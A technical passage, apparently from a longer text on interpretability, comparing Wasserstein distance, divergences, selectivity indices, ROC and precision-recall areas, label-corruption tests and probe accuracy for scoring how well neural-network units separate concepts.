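Wasserstein-2 ranks C first, which suits an auditor looking for rare, strong responses. It is also far more sensitive to bad data than Wasserstein-1. If one of 10,000 concept inputs is a corrupted file that gives B an activation of 1,000, B's Wasserstein-1 distance rises from 0.2 to 0.3, while its Wasserstein-2 distance rises from 0.2 to 10.

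### Groups that do not overlap

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that when two distributions are each concentrated at a single value, their Wasserstein distance is the gap between those values. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows that the distance also keeps growing as two normal curves move apart, while JS levels off. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, shifts of 10 and 20 each give a JS divergence within 0.001 of 1 bit.

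The main argument of *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which trains a network to generate realistic data, rests on this property. If the generated data do not overlap with the real data, JS is flat and provides no gradient for training the network. A researcher scoring a finished unit doesn't need a gradient. A threshold between two groups separates them equally well whether the gap is 10 or 20.

The distance between two distributions is sometimes the quantity of interest. Jang and colleagues simulated pairs of event sequences that differed in their rates and in a time shift, then trained a small network to recover these differences. With ten transport costs as inputs, the network explained 99% of the variation in the size of the shift, compared with 70% for ten bin-by-bin JS values. For the two rates, it explained about 82%, compared with 64 and 68%. The benefit was smaller on real recordings, where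 adding transport distances to four networks that classify visual stimuli from the spikes of retinal cells changed the ROC area by between −0.002 and +0.024. Spike times are also measured in seconds, which mean the same for every cell, whereas activations have no such shared unit.

### Putting units on a common scale

Multiplying a unit's activations by ten multiplies the Wasserstein distance by ten but leaves KL, JS and the ROC area unchanged. In a sparse autoencoder, the scale of a latent's activations can be arbitrary. The decoder sums the terms f_i(x)d_i, where f_i(x) is the latent's activation and d_i is its direction, so multiplying the activations by ten and dividing the direction by ten leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Setting every direction to length 1 fixes the scale, and the activation then measures how far the latent moves the reconstructed layer.

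A unit with large activations can also have a large distance even when its two distributions overlap heavily. If B's activations were 100 times larger, its distance would be 20, far above those of the other three units, but its two bell curves would still almost coincide. Ranking by raw distance may therefore mostly pick out units with large activations. This could be why *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* selected different neurons with the Wasserstein distance than with scale-free scores.

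Three common remedies are to divide the distance by the unit's standard deviation, to divide it by the range (the highest activation minus the lowest), or to replace the activations with their ranks before computing the distance. The table assumes 10,000 inputs with the concept and 10,000 without. Ranks run from 0 to 1 over all inputs, and tied inputs share their average rank.

| Unit | Distance / standard deviation | Distance / range | Distance between ranks |
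|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.295 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| D | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

All three methods break the tie between B and C in favour of B. C's tail inflates its standard deviation and range, and ranking discards how far out the tail lies. Normalising therefore removes much of the reason for using Wasserstein distance to find rare activations.

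The methods cause different problems for units that are mostly zero, such as sparse-autoencoder latents. A latent that rarely fires has a small standard deviation over the whole sample, so dividing by that standard deviation inflates the score and makes it depend on the concept's base rate. For unit A, the score rises from 1.28 in a balanced sample to 5.8 when only 1 input in 1,000 has the concept, although P and Q do not change. A perfect on/off detector scores 2 if half of the inputs have its concept and 32 if 1 in 1,000 do. Dividing by the standard deviation of the contrast set alone avoids the dependence on the base rate, but the score is then infinite for any latent that never fires outside its concept.

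The range of a mostly-zero latent equals its highest activation. If one of A's concept inputs had an activation of 50 instead of 1, the range-normalised score would fall from 0.59 to 0.012. A high percentile of the non-zero activations would be a more stable divisor than the maximum.

Ranking ties all the zeros and squeezes the active inputs into the remaining ranks. If a latent is active on 1% of inputs, its weakest and strongest activations are at most 0.01 apart on a rank scale from 0 to 1, so ranking effectively turns it into an on/off unit. In a balanced sample, if the concept pushes activations in one direction only, the Wasserstein distance between ranks equals the ROC area minus one half. The two scores differ for D because increases and decreases in activation cancel in the ROC area but not in the distance.

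Ramdas and colleagues build a significance test from a related transformation, which replaces each concept activation with the share of contrast inputs at or below it. They prove that the test works for continuous distributions of any shape, but a latent that is exactly zero on most inputs does not have a continuous distribution.

### Wasserstein neurons

Research on "Wasserstein neurons" uses the same distance to measure how far a neuron's outputs are from a normal distribution, rather than how well the neuron separates concepts. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) studied neurons in the language models Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. To compare the shapes of output distributions whose ranges vary widely, they rescaled each neuron's outputs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then computed the Wasserstein-1 distance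 from a standard normal distribution. Most neurons were close to normal (a randomly chosen one in Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.050), but each layer also had a few with very irregular outputs, such as one with a distance of 0.524.

In Llama-3-8B, the researchers pruned the 3% of neurons with the highest distance in each layer by setting many of their weights to zero. This damaged the model more than pruning a random 3%, or the 3% with the highest average output, variance or weights. The high-distance neurons also tended to give very different outputs for similar inputs, which the researchers call mapping difficulty and treat as a form of entanglement.

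Distance from normal doesn't measure how well a neuron separates concepts, because it is calculated without labels from the pooled activations on all inputs. A neuron that is on for a random half of inputs separates no concepts, yet its distance from normal is 0.535, slightly more than the entangled neuron's. If a neuron's activations are standard normal on inputs without a concept and average 6 on inputs with it, the neuron separates that concept almost perfectly. But if only 1 input in 1,000 has the concept, the pooled distribution is only about 0.02 from normal.

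The irregular shapes may still come from mixing different kinds of input. When Sawmya and colleagues sorted the inputs into 16 clusters, the average distance within clusters was lower for 98% of the Wasserstein neurons in one layer, with a median drop of 42%. But each cluster had its own pruned copy of the weights, and pruning alone makes outputs more normal, so clustering may not account for the whole drop. The number of normal curves needed to fit a neuron's outputs was almost unrelated to how much the neuron gained from clustering (R² of at most 0.001), so treating each bump in a distribution as a concept would be a mistake.

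A follow-up paper, *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), linked these neurons to grammar. A pre-activation is a neuron's value before the network applies its activation function. The researchers took the 1% of neurons per layer with the highest distance and set their negative pre-activations to zero. As a control, they did the same to the neurons closest to normal, using enough of them to harm the model's general text prediction by a similar amount. That took 40% of neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. The next table shows results from a test called TSE, which measures how often a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%.

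| Model | Unchanged | Top 1% by distance | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

On a broader grammar test, BLiMP, the losses were only 2 to 5 percentage points. On eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and common sense, the control did more damage on average in Llama (11 points against 4) and Mistral (8 against 1), which suggests that the Wasserstein neurons are particularly important for grammar. In Qwen the two interventions were about equally harmful (1.7 and 2.0 points), so the evidence for a special role in grammar is weaker.

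A neuron's outputs could also be far from normal merely because they are skewed or heavy-tailed. Kong and colleagues checked this in Llama by comparing the top 1% of neurons on different measures. They calculated overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap between distance from normal and mapping difficulty was 0.67 to 0.83, depending on the layer. Distance's overlap with skewness was 0.24 to 0.53, and its overlap with kurtosis was only 0.08 to 0.28, so most of the neurons farthest from normal are not among the most heavy-tailed in their layers.

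The researchers used grammatical labels only after selecting the neurons. For one neuron in Pythia-1.4B, they listed the pairs of similar inputs that it separates most, and most of those inputs were grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". To show that the neuron separates prepositions from determiners, someone would still have to label the tokens and compare P with Q.

### What a gap means to later layers

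Equal Wasserstein distances between activations can have very different effects. Llama's activation function, SiLU, turns x into x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is always −5 without a concept and −3 with it. The Wasserstein distance is 2, but after SiLU the values are −0.03 and −0.14, only 0.11 apart. Pre-activations of 3 and 5 are also 2 apart, but after SiLU the gap is 2.11. A paper that reports a Wasserstein distance therefore needs to specify where in the network the activations come from.

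A small gap can still have a large effect on the output. In another experiment, Kong and colleagues reversed the sign of SiLU's negative outputs in the 2% of neurons with the largest distances. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.50 to 2,277. SiLU never returns less than about −0.28, so no value changed by more than about 0.56 before the network multiplied it by another number. The size of the distance is therefore not a reliable guide to the effect on the output.

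### Other uses of the distance

Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, replaced KL with the Wasserstein distance in the definition of mutual information. For an activation x and a concept label c, their measure is

$$I_W(x;c) = W\big(P(c,x),\,P(c)P(x)\big)$$

The formula requires a distance between pairs of label and activation. If transport can change a pair's activation but not its label, the formula simplifies to 2π(1 − π)W₁(P, Q), where π is the base rate. The score then depends on both the scale of the activations and the base rate. Unit A, for example, scores 0.295 in a balanced sample and 0.0012 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

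Ozair and colleagues wanted a better objective for training networks. With n samples, no reliable lower bound on mutual information can exceed about log n, which is a problem when two inputs share a lot of information. They trained networks on 50,000 pairs of images made from handwritten characters. A method based on mutual information worked almost perfectly with one or two characters per image but much worse with three, for which the theory requires about 137,000 examples. The Wasserstein version also got worse, but more gradually. This advantage hardly matters for scoring a unit against a yes/no label, because the unit and label can share at most 1 bit of information.

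The distance can also compare two units. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use it to find latents with similar meanings in different layers of a language model. They take the tokens that activate a latent most strongly and weight each by its share of the total activation. Activations of 6, 3 and 1 become weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and multiplying the activations by ten leaves the weights unchanged. To compare latents from two layers, the method represents every token by its full list of activations in one of those layers. The distance between the latents measures how far one weighted set of tokens must move to match the other. Because the weights are shares and the tokens are points in the layer's activation space, the scale of an individual latent doesn't affect the distance.

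Cao and colleagues tested 100 matches in each setting and had a language model judge whether the two latents in each match had similar descriptions. Between neighbouring layers of Gemma-2-2B, it accepted 59% of their matches, compared with 27% for the best alternative. In GPT-2, the figures were 68% and 66%. The researchers also replaced latents with their matches and measured how well the model still predicted text. For the same Gemma layers, the loss was nearly identical for every method, from 2.7477 to 2.7480, so the advantage there appeared only in the descriptions.

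## Selectivity indices, precision and ROC area for a single unit

The divergences and the Wasserstein distance compare two whole distributions. Many researchers use simpler scores that treat the activation as a detector, assuming that the concept is more likely to be present when the activation is higher. These scores are easy to compute and explain, but the assumption fails for some units, and a few of the scores can rate a poor detector as nearly perfect.

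### Comparing averages

The class selectivity index comes from neuroscience. Morcos and colleagues used this version for image networks:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for one class only.

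The selectivity index stays between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative, as in the units Morcos and colleagues studied. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* subtracts each cell's baseline activity, so a response can fall below zero. A cell with a response of 3 to faces and −1 to houses would then have an index of 4/2 = 2. The study sets the index to 1 in such cases, and to −1 when the signs are reversed. Many language-model neurons have negative averages and would need a similar correction.

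Among the four test units, A has a selectivity index of 0.97. Like the Skaggs index, the selectivity index is at its maximum, here 1, for B and C, and is undefined for D. Adding 10 to all of B's activations would lower B's index to 0.01.

The index also overlooks units that switch off for a concept. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) found such "selectively off" units in small networks trained on artificial patterns. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for nine classes and 0 for a tenth. It identifies the tenth class perfectly, but its index is 0.06 because the index compares one of the nine with all the other classes.

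Another score, d-prime, divides the difference in means by the typical spread within the two groups:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_P-\mu_Q}{\sqrt{(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2)/2}}$$

D-prime doesn't change when you add a constant to the activations or multiply them by a positive number, so it works for units with negative values. Cohen's d, which is common in machine learning, is nearly the same. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* computes d-prime for faces against other objects in every millisecond after a picture appears, and keeps cells whose peak d-prime is at least 0.2. This cut-off is lenient, because Unit B has a d-prime of exactly 0.2 and its two bell curves almost coincide.

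### Thresholds and rankings

Precision among the top activations is popular because it requires few labels. In one well-known version, people look at the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly, and the unit counts as an object detector if more than 75% of those images show the same thing. The score doesn't measure how the unit responds to concept inputs outside the top 60.

Informedness takes misses into account. It equals recall minus the false-alarm rate, or equivalently recall plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of contrast inputs that leave the unit off. Researchers usually report its maximum over all thresholds.

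The ROC area requires no threshold because it compares random pairs of concept and contrast inputs. For an on/off unit, it equals (1 + informedness)/2. For normally distributed activations with the same spread for both groups of inputs, it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

The correlation between activation and label also needs no threshold:

$$\rho = \frac{(\mu_P-\mu_Q)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma}$$

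Here π is the base rate and σ is the standard deviation of the activation over all inputs. The table assumes 10,000 inputs with the concept and 10,000 without.

| Unit | d-prime | Precision in top 60 | Maximum informedness | ROC area | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 98% | 0.59 | 0.795 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.20 | 65% | 0.08 | 0.556 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.12 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.06 |
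| D | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unit D separates the concept perfectly, but its ROC area is 0.5, the chance level. Half of its concept inputs have an activation of +1, above every contrast input, and the other half have −1, below every contrast input, so their contributions to the area average out to 0.5. An area of 0.5 can therefore mean either that a unit carries no information about the concept or that the concept pushes its activation both ways. Replacing D's activation with its absolute value would raise the area to 1. Computing the JS divergence as well is a quick check for such units, because a high divergence with a ROC area near 0.5 indicates that the activation moves in both directions.

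An area well below 0.5 is also informative. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition* uses the ROC area to measure which of two kinds of trial a mouse's neurons prefer, and treats values below 0.5 as a preference for the opposite kind. A selectively off unit has an area of 0, which is as useful as an area of 1, so it is better to rank units by how far their area is from 0.5 than by the area itself.

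C has the opposite problem to D. Its rare high activations are near-certain evidence of the concept, but only 1% of concept inputs have them. Those inputs score higher than the contrast input in every comparison, and the other 99% do so half the time, so the ROC area is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. A tail that covers a share s of concept inputs can add at most s/2 to the area, however far out it lies. C's precision in the top 60 is perfect, but that depends on the sample. With 1,000 concept inputs among a million, only about 10 would lie in C's tail, and nearly all of the other 50 places would go to contrast inputs.

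### ROC area or precision–recall area

The precision–recall area is the average precision as the threshold moves down through the concept inputs. Many researchers recommend it over the ROC area when the concept is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues dispute this advice in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024). They searched more than 1.5 million papers for its origin and found that authors often repeat it without a citation or cite papers that don't argue for it.

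Their own argument starts from two formulas. Take a random concept input with activation t. Let F(t) be the share of contrast inputs above t, and S(t) the share of all inputs above t. If there are no ties, then

$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F(t)], \qquad \text{precision–recall area} = 1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{S(t)}\right]$$

The ROC area gives every false alarm the same weight. The precision–recall area weights each one by 1/S(t), which is largest at high thresholds, so false alarms among the strongest activations lower it the most. Suppose a contrast input ranks just above a concept input. Swapping them improves the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves the precision–recall area more when the pair is nearer the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter, and that a low base rate alone is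 not enough to decide it.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, and the next table uses the threshold that maximises it.

| Unit | Precision–recall area, base rate 1 in 2 | Same, 1 in 1,000 | Best F1, base rate 1 in 2 | Same, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 0.034 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.0012 | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.011 | 0.67 | 0.020 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

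B has a slightly higher precision–recall area than C in a balanced sample, but C's area is about nine times B's when the concept is rare. B has the highest ROC area at every base rate. C is the better choice for an auditor who will read only the few strongest activations, and B is better for one who wants a weak signal about every input.

Both scores in this table should be compared with a baseline. An uninformative unit has a precision–recall area equal to the base rate, so A's area of 0.034 is 34 times the chance level. In a balanced sample, marking every input as positive gives an F1 of 0.67, so B, C and D do no better on F1 than this baseline. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes detecting 500 concepts in text, reports F1 at several class balances alongside the ROC area, because most concepts are rare in real text.

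The precision–recall area can also favour groups of inputs in which the concept is more common. Suppose a unit monitors requests in two languages, and harmful requests make up 5% of one and 1% of the other. Most of the highest activations will probably come from the first language, so improvements there raise the score more. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with these base rates. At each step they tried 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the best one. When they chose by precision–recall area, the ranking improved in the 5% group and got worse in the 1% group. When they chose by ROC area, it improved in both. On real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar and closer to this pattern where they differed more.

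### The Monarch butterfly unit

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* compares several of these scores on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The researchers scored about 5,200 units from the network's last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly.

Many more units looked specialised by the selectivity index than by precision. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 in their top 60 images. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had only 11 images of its favoured class among its top 100. Another unit had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but neither class was the most common among the images that activated it most strongly.

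The index can be so misleading here because many of these units are at zero for most images. Their averages depend heavily on how often they are active, and a few images can determine the result. A unit that is activated by only one image in the dataset has an index of 1 for that image's class. Conversely, a unit that is strongly active for every class, but always slightly more so for one, can have an index of 0.06 even though all its top images come from that class.

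The study's main example is a unit that responds to Monarch butterflies, unit 1199 in layer fc6. Its selectivity index is 0.92, and its precision is 0.98 because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show Monarchs. But the dataset has 1,241 Monarch images, so a threshold just below the top 60 includes only 5% of them. Monarch images appear over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all.

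Lowering the threshold finds more Monarchs but lets in far more other images. The unit's maximum informedness of 0.82 looks high, even though, according to the paper, more than 99% of the images that activate the unit at that threshold are not Monarchs. The paper's other figures imply a slightly lower percentage. Because 5.8% of Monarchs have an activation of zero, recall is at most 94.2%, so an informedness of 0.82 implies a false-alarm rate of at most 12.2%. At those limits, about 88,000 other images and 1,169 Monarchs would activate the unit, so 98.7% of the activating images would be false alarms.

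Both figures can be true of one unit because the base rate is low. Only 1 image in 581 is a Monarch, so the odds start at 1 to 580. The threshold has a recall of 94.2% and a false-alarm rate of 12.2%, so an activation above it multiplies the odds of a Monarch by about 8, which is far too little for high precision. If half of the images were Monarchs, the same threshold would give a precision of about 89%. An activation in the top 60 multiplies the odds by about 34,000.

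Informedness gives recall and the false-alarm rate equal weight, however many inputs each is based on, so the threshold that maximises it suits a balanced sample. Precision at that threshold is a harsh test when there are 580 other images for every butterfly. But a less extreme threshold doesn't support the claim that AlexNet contains object detectors either. For each unit, the researchers also counted the images of one class that rank above every image of any other class. For the best unit in the three layers, another Monarch unit, 8% of Monarchs ranked this high. This measure is also harsh, since one mislabelled butterfly near the top could reduce it almost to zero, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to be false alarms.

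Newer networks gave similar results. An earlier project had labelled 49 units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 as bus detectors because the image regions that activate them overlap with buses. In a test with 300 bus images among 100,000, each of these units had fewer than 60 bus images among the 100 images that activated it most. One of the two VGG-16 units with the largest overlaps was active on 99% of bus images, but also on 64% of the others. The researchers accept that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of definition. They suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

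### Misses among sparse-autoencoder latents

Like the butterfly unit, a sparse-autoencoder latent can look coherent in its strongest activations but miss many other inputs with the same meaning. Tian and colleagues found that some interpretable latents miss most texts similar to their top examples, and that a latent's interpretability correlates only weakly (0.24) with how reliably it activates. Latents were also less reliable on average in wider autoencoders. One known cause of missed inputs is absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for mathematics, stays off because a more specific one, such as algebra, is on. The test excludes latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, so the results don't show whether the rarest latents are more or less reliable.

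Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a further cause in autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring latents for each input and set the rest to zero. They paraphrased texts and measured how often a latent that was active on the original stayed active. For rare latents in GPT-2 (those active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs), this rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as k rose from 32 to 128. The number of latents in the autoencoder made little difference.

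A larger k improved reconstruction but also put more latents close to the cut-off, where a small change in wording can push them out. Latents nearest the cut-off dropped out in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest above it in 0.6%. Changing the training objective to stabilise the ranking of latents near the cut-off raised the reliability of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points.

In this kind of autoencoder, a latent's recall therefore depends partly on its competitors. A zero may mean that the concept is absent or that other latents had slightly higher scores. Computing the ROC area from pre-selection values would show how much of the lost recall is due to competition. Some misses may also be correct, because a latent for a particular word or construction should turn off when a paraphrase removes that word or construction.

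### Testing a score with corrupted labels

The butterfly unit shows that a score can hide either misses or false alarms. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for the scores themselves. A good score should fall when the label becomes too narrow for the unit, and also when it becomes too broad. The procedure works for any score, including a divergence:

1. Compute the score with the correct labels.
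2. For the missing-labels test, pick a random half of the concept inputs, relabel them as lacking the concept, and recompute the score.
3. For the extra-labels test, restore the correct labels. Then pick as many random contrast inputs as there are concept inputs, relabel them as having the concept, and recompute.
4. Repeat this for many units, and count how often each corruption lowers the score by more than a small margin.

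Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and used a margin of 0.001. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in both tests. The next table applies the procedure to unit A at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | As many false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| ROC area | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.648 |
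| Maximum informedness | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.295 |
| Selectivity index | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.937 |
| KL from concept to contrast (bits) | 3.02 | 3.00 | 1.15 |
| JS divergence (bits) | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.144 |
| F1 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 0.097 |
| Precision–recall area | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Correlation | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Mutual information / label entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Precision rises slightly when the label becomes too broad, because false labels turn a few of the unit's false alarms into apparent hits. The ROC area, informedness and JS divergence hardly change when half the labels are missing. A random half of the concept inputs has the same distribution as all of them, so P stays the same. The other half joins the contrast set, but makes up only 1 in 2,000 of it, so Q barely changes. When the concept is rare, any score that depends only on P and Q will also hardly change, unless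 tiny changes in Q affect it strongly, as they can with KL. The last four scores in the table also depend on the base rate, and they fall in both tests.

The selectivity index does even worse for a perfect on/off unit. Adding false labels leaves the index at exactly 1, because the contrast average is still zero, and removing half the labels lowers it only by the base rate.

### Results for 18 scores

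Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 scores, using real units from image and language models in eight settings and simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table lists their name for each score beside the one used here, because they swap the roles of activation and label. The two test columns give the share of real units whose score fell.

| Score | Their name | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
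|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | recall | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Recall | precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| (1 + informedness)/2 | inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails |
| ROC area | inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Difference in means | MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Accuracy | accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Precision–recall area | inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
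| Precision–recall area, roles swapped | AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Overlap | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |

Overlap is the number of inputs that have the concept and turn the unit on, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions. It always ranks units in the same order as F1. Cosine similarity is like correlation, but without subtracting the averages.

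The swapped precision–recall area, which is easy to mistake for the usual one, takes "unit on" as the truth and uses the label to predict it. With yes/no labels and a rarely active unit, it is close to precision multiplied by recall. The usual area ranks inputs by activation. It failed one simulated case, in which the concept covers half of the inputs, because doubling the labels marks every input as having the concept, so precision can't fall.

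Results from individual datasets support the explanation that rare concepts cause most of the failures. In two settings with bird photographs, where every concept covers at least 5% of the images, the ROC area fell for all units in both tests. For output units of an ImageNet classifier, where most concepts cover about 0.1% of the images, it fell for only 21% of units in the missing-labels test. Replacing the randomly chosen "too narrow" and "too broad" labels with real subclasses and superclasses from a dictionary of word meanings did not change which scores passed.

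This agrees with McDermott and colleagues more than it seems to. Missing labels produce apparent false alarms among the unit's strongest activations, which count for much more in the precision–recall area than in the ROC area. The label tests favor that weighting because they measure whether a label fits a unit. They don't show that the precision–recall area is better for every rare concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score identifies the correct concept. For units with a known concept, mostly output neurons, they scored every unit–concept pair and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. A perfect result is 1, and guessing gives about 0. Averaged over ten settings, the results were 0.88 for correlation, 0.87 for cosine similarity, 0.84 for the swapped precision–recall area and 0.81 for F1. The ROC area got 0.76, the difference in means 0.70, the usual precision–recall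 area 0.69 and precision 0.67.

Passing the label tests therefore doesn't guarantee a good ranking. The informedness score, which fails them, also reached 0.81, well above the usual precision–recall area, which nearly passes. On one of the bird settings, where no concept is very rare, the ROC area did slightly better than correlation (0.896 versus 0.888). In that setting, adding 1 to every activation reduced cosine similarity's result from 0.90 to 0.04 and left all the other scores unchanged, so correlation is safer than cosine similarity.

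### From explaining a unit to measuring separation

These tests are for finding the concept that best describes a given unit. Someone measuring separability usually starts with the concept and asks how differently a unit responds to it. Unit A's ROC area stays at 0.795 when half the labels are missing. This is not a fault when measuring separability, because the unit separates a random half of its concept inputs from everything else about as well as it separates all of them.

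The failure matters when someone claims that the unit detects this concept in particular. The contrast set then needs near misses, such as other breeds when the dog unit is tested on golden retrievers. Balancing the sample doesn't provide them, because a sample of half golden retrievers and half random images still includes few other dogs. Reporting precision at the natural base rate does help, because precision drops if most of the dogs that activate the unit are not golden retrievers.

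The extra-labels test carries over more directly, because labels can be too broad or wrong in either kind of study. If a score stays high when half of the labelled inputs lack the concept, researchers can't use it to detect bad labels. They also can't use it to distinguish a unit that responds to every input that contains the concept from one that responds to half of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient. Unit D shows why passing is not enough, because its correlation with the concept is zero under any version of the labels. Their ranking of scores also comes mainly from output neurons, which are trained to respond to a single class, and they warn that hidden units may behave differently.

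Agreement between two scores also does not confirm what a unit detects, since both may respond to the same flaw in the contrast set. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) looked for latents that respond to reasoning. It ranked latents in a Gemma model by ROC area and took the top 100, requiring an area of at least 0.6, a Cohen's d of at least 0.3 and a strict significance test. Ranking by Cohen's d gave similar results. But 95 of the 100 latents depended on particular tokens common in reasoning text. The paper then used a language model to look for counterexamples to the remaining five, and none of the five proved to be a genuine reasoning latent.

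## Accuracy of trained probes

The scores so far are computed directly from a unit's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the concept from activations, and its accuracy on new inputs is the separability score. A probe can combine units, so it can detect a concept spread across many of them. But the score depends on the probe as well as the activations.

### How researchers train a probe

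The most common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation x_j by a weight w_j, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{concept}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct label. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, choose its strength on a validation set, and compute the final score on test inputs not used in training.

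The sum can cover one unit, a few selected units or a whole layer. With one unit, the probability always rises as the activation rises, or always falls if training gives the unit a negative weight. The probe therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the activation or in reverse, so its ROC area is either the unit's own or 1 minus that.

A probe that reads a whole layer can be much more accurate than one that reads a single unit. The best rule for reading unit B has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on concept inputs and on contrast inputs) of only 54%. If a layer had 100 units like B, with independent noise, a probe that added up their activations would reach 84%, and with 400 units it would reach 98%. An accurate whole-layer probe is therefore no evidence that any single unit separates the concept.

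The probe's weights don't show which units carry the concept either. Suppose unit Y outputs random noise, and unit X outputs the same noise plus 1 when the concept is present. X minus Y is then 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so the probe gives both units weights of equal size, even though Y by itself carries no information about the concept.

### The best possible accuracy

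Any yes/no rule for reading a unit amounts to a set S of activation values for which the answer is "present". Its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(S) + 1 - Q(S)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + P(S) - Q(S)\big]$$

The best rule maximizes P(S) − Q(S), and the maximum is the total variation between P and Q. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + total variation)/2, which is 79.5% for A, 54.0% for B, 50.5% for C and 100% for D. The same formula holds for a whole layer if P and Q are distributions over the activations of all its units together.

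A real probe can fall well short of this limit if it can't express the best rule. Suppose unit D is −1 or +1, equally often, when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A single threshold between 0 and 1 correctly identifies the half of the concept inputs at +1 and gives no false positives, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Logistic regression does worse because the inputs at +1 push its weight up as much as those at −1 push it down. The weight ends at zero, and every input gets a probability of 50%. In a real sample, small imbalances would change some of the yes/no answers, but the ROC area would stay at 0.5.

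### The accuracy trap

Plain accuracy counts every input equally, so when a concept is rare (for example, present in 1,000 of a million inputs), the score depends mostly on the inputs without it.

| Detector | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "absent" | 1,000 | 0 | 99.90% | 50% |
| Unit A | 400 | 9,990 | 98.96% | 79.5% |
| An excellent probe | 100 | 100 | 99.98% | 95% |

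The excellent probe's accuracy is only 0.08 percentage points higher than that of a probe that does nothing. Unit A has lower accuracy than both, even though it detects 600 of the 1,000 concept inputs.

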